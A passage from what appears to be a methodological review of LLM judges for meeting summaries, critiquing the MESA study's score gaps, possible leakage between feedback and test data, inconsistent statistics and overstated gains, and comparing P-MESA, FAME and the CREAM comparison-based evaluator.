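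Averaging may have weakened all of MESA's correlations. They are negative, which fits the overall quality score, whereas the scores for each error type rise when there is an error. The paper doesn't say explicitly which score the researchers used. If they used the overall score, a detected language error may hardly have changed it, because other errors in the same summary also affect it. This would help explain why the three-step judge detected language errors with a balanced accuracy of 90.4% but had a correlation of only −0.23 with their presence.

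#### The distance from human scores

When the researchers repeated the assessment three times, discussion made MESA's scores vary less for six of the eight error types. But discussion also made the judge, which was already too harsh, even harsher on all eight types. The table shows the difference between the judge's average score and the human average, on the scale from 0 to 5.

| Error type | G-Eval | Three steps only | With discussion | With feedback | With both |
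|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | 0.56 | 0.73 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.22 |
| Repetition | 1.97 | 2.36 | 2.60 | 1.87 | 1.71 |
| Incoherence | 2.30 | 2.92 | 2.96 | 2.15 | 1.53 |
| Wrong reference | 2.60 | 2.77 | 3.24 | 2.70 | 2.46 |
| Hallucination | 1.10 | 1.50 | 2.03 | 1.17 | 1.06 |
| Language | 2.07 | 2.73 | 2.87 | 2.02 | 2.13 |
| Structure | 2.53 | 2.79 | 3.06 | 2.34 | 2.33 |
| Irrelevance | 1.68 | 1.91 | 2.39 | 1.70 | 1.83 |

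Without feedback, discussion moved the judge's scores further from the human average on every error type. With feedback, the gap shrank, by 1.4 points for incoherence. It stayed above 2 points for wrong reference, language and structure, which is large on a scale of 5. The paper states that feedback made the gap smaller than the baselines', but for language and irrelevance the full system was further from the human average than G-Eval was.

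Excessive harshness can also hide errors. Before feedback, MESA's average score for language errors was about 3.8, while the difference in the table implies that the human average was about 1. If a judge gives a summary with one clumsy phrase a 4, it can give a barely readable summary only one point more.

The difference between averages is a crude measure, though, because a judge could give every summary the human average and have a difference of zero without detecting any errors. Feedback that only made MESA deduct less would also narrow the gap. But lowering every score by the same amount wouldn't change the correlations, and most of them improved, so the feedback must have changed more than the general level of the scores.

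### Reasons to doubt the size of the gain

The most serious concern is that the feedback may have come from the same summaries as the test. The paper doesn't describe a separate set of summaries for writing the report. If there was none, the judge was tested on summaries whose correct scores had already been used to write its feedback. The report summarizes patterns, so it can't have contained the correct score for each of 170 texts. But it could have revealed how strict these particular annotators were, which would improve the judge's agreement with them more than with anyone else.

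The experiment also doesn't show that the copies of GPT-4o learned anything from one another. The gain from discussion could come from repetition, because the version with discussion used about five times as many calls, and Kirstein and colleagues didn't test five independent assessments with the same moderator. In the experiments described in Section 6, a vote without discussion or a second look accounted for most of the benefit. For a team with a limited budget, feedback without discussion is a reasonable compromise. It needs 24 calls instead of 120, and its average correlation was −0.32 instead of −0.43.

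Some of the statistics are hard to reconcile. With 170 summaries, any correlation stronger than about 0.15 would be significant at the 5% level. Yet the paper marks the full system's −0.35 for wrong references as not significant and ROUGE's 0.19 for the same error type as significant, and no single sample size fits both results. The size of the collection is also unclear, because an appendix table lists 200 summaries, 169 of them with errors. If the 170 in the test were the ones with errors, the study included almost no error-free summaries and can't show how often MESA would report errors in a summary that has none.

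The paper gives several figures for the average improvement over earlier methods. The figure is 0.25 in the abstract, about 0.2 for the presence of errors and 0.25 for their severity in the introduction, and 0.1 and 0.15 in the results section. Calculated from the published tables, the full system's average advantage over G-Eval in Spearman's correlation is 0.19 for presence and 0.20 for severity. The 0.1 matches the average of all four versions of MESA. The full system does better than G-Eval on these data, but the abstract overstates the advantage.

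The summaries are also dated. They came from LED, DialogLED, Pegasus-X, GPT-3.5 and Phi-3, and the older models made different mistakes from the newer ones. In the group's first study, 77% of Pegasus-X's summaries repeated themselves and 66% were incoherent, compared with 20% and 26% of GPT-3.5's. Each model left out important information in 97% of its summaries. MESA therefore improved most on errors that newer models already made less often. The judge, GPT-4o, is also several generations old, and a current model might need less help from discussion or feedback.

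### Newer summaries and other judges

The group's later work gives some idea of how MESA's components perform on summaries from newer models. *Re-FRAME the Meeting Summarization SCOPE* (Kirstein, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) introduced P-MESA, which judges whether a summary suits a particular reader. P-MESA keeps MESA's three steps and GPT-4o, but the paper doesn't mention a discussion or a feedback report. On 48 summaries by GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, P-MESA detected factual errors with a balanced accuracy of 91.7%. Its severity scores had an average Spearman correlation of 0.76 with human ratings, far higher than any correlation in the MESA study.

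This makes it less certain that discussion is necessary. P-MESA gives a separate score for each quality, so averaging can't hide an error, and that may account for part of the difference. But the two studies also used different summaries, criteria and annotators, and 48 summaries is a small test. The results include no figure for completeness, the quality closest to omission, though they include one for "personal preferences", which the researchers had dropped from the final list.

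#### The same omission score for every summary

A second project, *You need to MIMIC to get FAME* (Kirstein, Khan and colleagues, 2025), addressed the shortage of meeting data by having language models play the participants in 800 invented meetings, 500 in English and 300 in German. Four models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, then summarised a sample of these meetings, and MESA scored the summaries.

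All 30 of Gemini's summaries of the German meetings got an omission score of 4 (standard deviation 0.00). The other models' scores varied almost as little. The summaries were limited to about 250 tokens for meetings of around 6,000 words, so all of them probably left out a great deal. But when all 30 summaries get the same score, a reader can't use it to identify which of them fail to mention the main decision.

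MESA's omission scores did differ between methods of summarizing. The paper that introduced P-MESA also presented FRAME, which extracts facts from a transcript before it writes the summary. On the invented English meetings, the median omission score was 4 for summaries that GPT-4o wrote directly. Every FRAME summary scored 1, so the scores did not distinguish between them.

Human raters need to confirm even the difference between the methods. FRAME used GPT-4o both to write its summaries and to check its facts, so GPT-4o may have missed the same things in both roles. The researchers asked people to rate personalised summaries but compared the general ones using only automatic scores.

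In the project with the invented meetings, Kirstein and colleagues reused the feedback method to rate how realistic the transcripts were. They adjusted the judge until its ratings differed from human ratings by less than 0.8 points on average. More feedback can evidently bring a judge closer to its raters. But the researchers stopped when they reached the target, so the figure may not hold for transcripts not used in the adjustment.

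#### An independent test of other judges

In *Comparison-Based Automatic Evaluation for Meeting Summarization*, Gong, Ai and colleagues at JPMorgan Chase and Columbia University tested other LLM judges on QMSum, but not MESA. They measured completeness much as FineSurE does (see section 2), by having GPT-4o check how many of up to 16 key facts each summary contained. Either the facts came from a human-written summary or GPT-4o extracted them from the transcript.

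| Model that wrote the summaries | Completeness, facts from a human summary | Completeness, facts GPT-4o chose from the transcript |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 56% | 90% |
| GPT-4 | 58% | 89% |
| GPT-4o | 78% | 99% |

When GPT-4o chose the facts, the score no longer counted many of the omissions. GPT-4o probably selected facts much as the models that wrote the summaries did, so its list lacked what they had left out. When GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 read the transcript instead, every model's summaries scored at least 99%. The first column is an imperfect standard, because a short human summary reflects one person's view of what mattered. Still, the comparison suggests that a list of key facts protects against masked omissions only if a person or a dissimilar model chooses the facts.

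Gong and colleagues conclude that the judges favoured their own summaries. The table doesn't clearly support this for GPT-4o. When GPT-4o chose the facts, its own summaries gained 21 percentage points and the other models' summaries gained 31 and 34, although its own had less room to rise.

GPT-4o also had trouble judging factual errors. On 139 examples from the bank's own Zoom meetings, its factuality scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.11 with human judgments, which is indistinguishable from zero in a sample that size. Errors were fairly rare in these summaries, which by itself weakens a correlation, but Gong and colleagues also report frequent false alarms. Even on FRANK, the collection of news summaries from section 2, they measured a balanced accuracy of only 61.5%, compared with the 91.8% that FineSurE's developers had reported for GPT-4o.

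Their own solution, CREAM, has GPT-4o compare two summaries at a time. It extracts the key facts from the two summaries combined, checks which facts each one contains, and ranks the models by their wins. The ranking matched the one based on human summaries for both completeness and conciseness, but the test included only three models, and a random order of three is correct one time in six. The method also can't detect an omission that both summaries share. If neither mentions that Ben objected to the delay, his objection never becomes a key fact, and neither summary loses a point.
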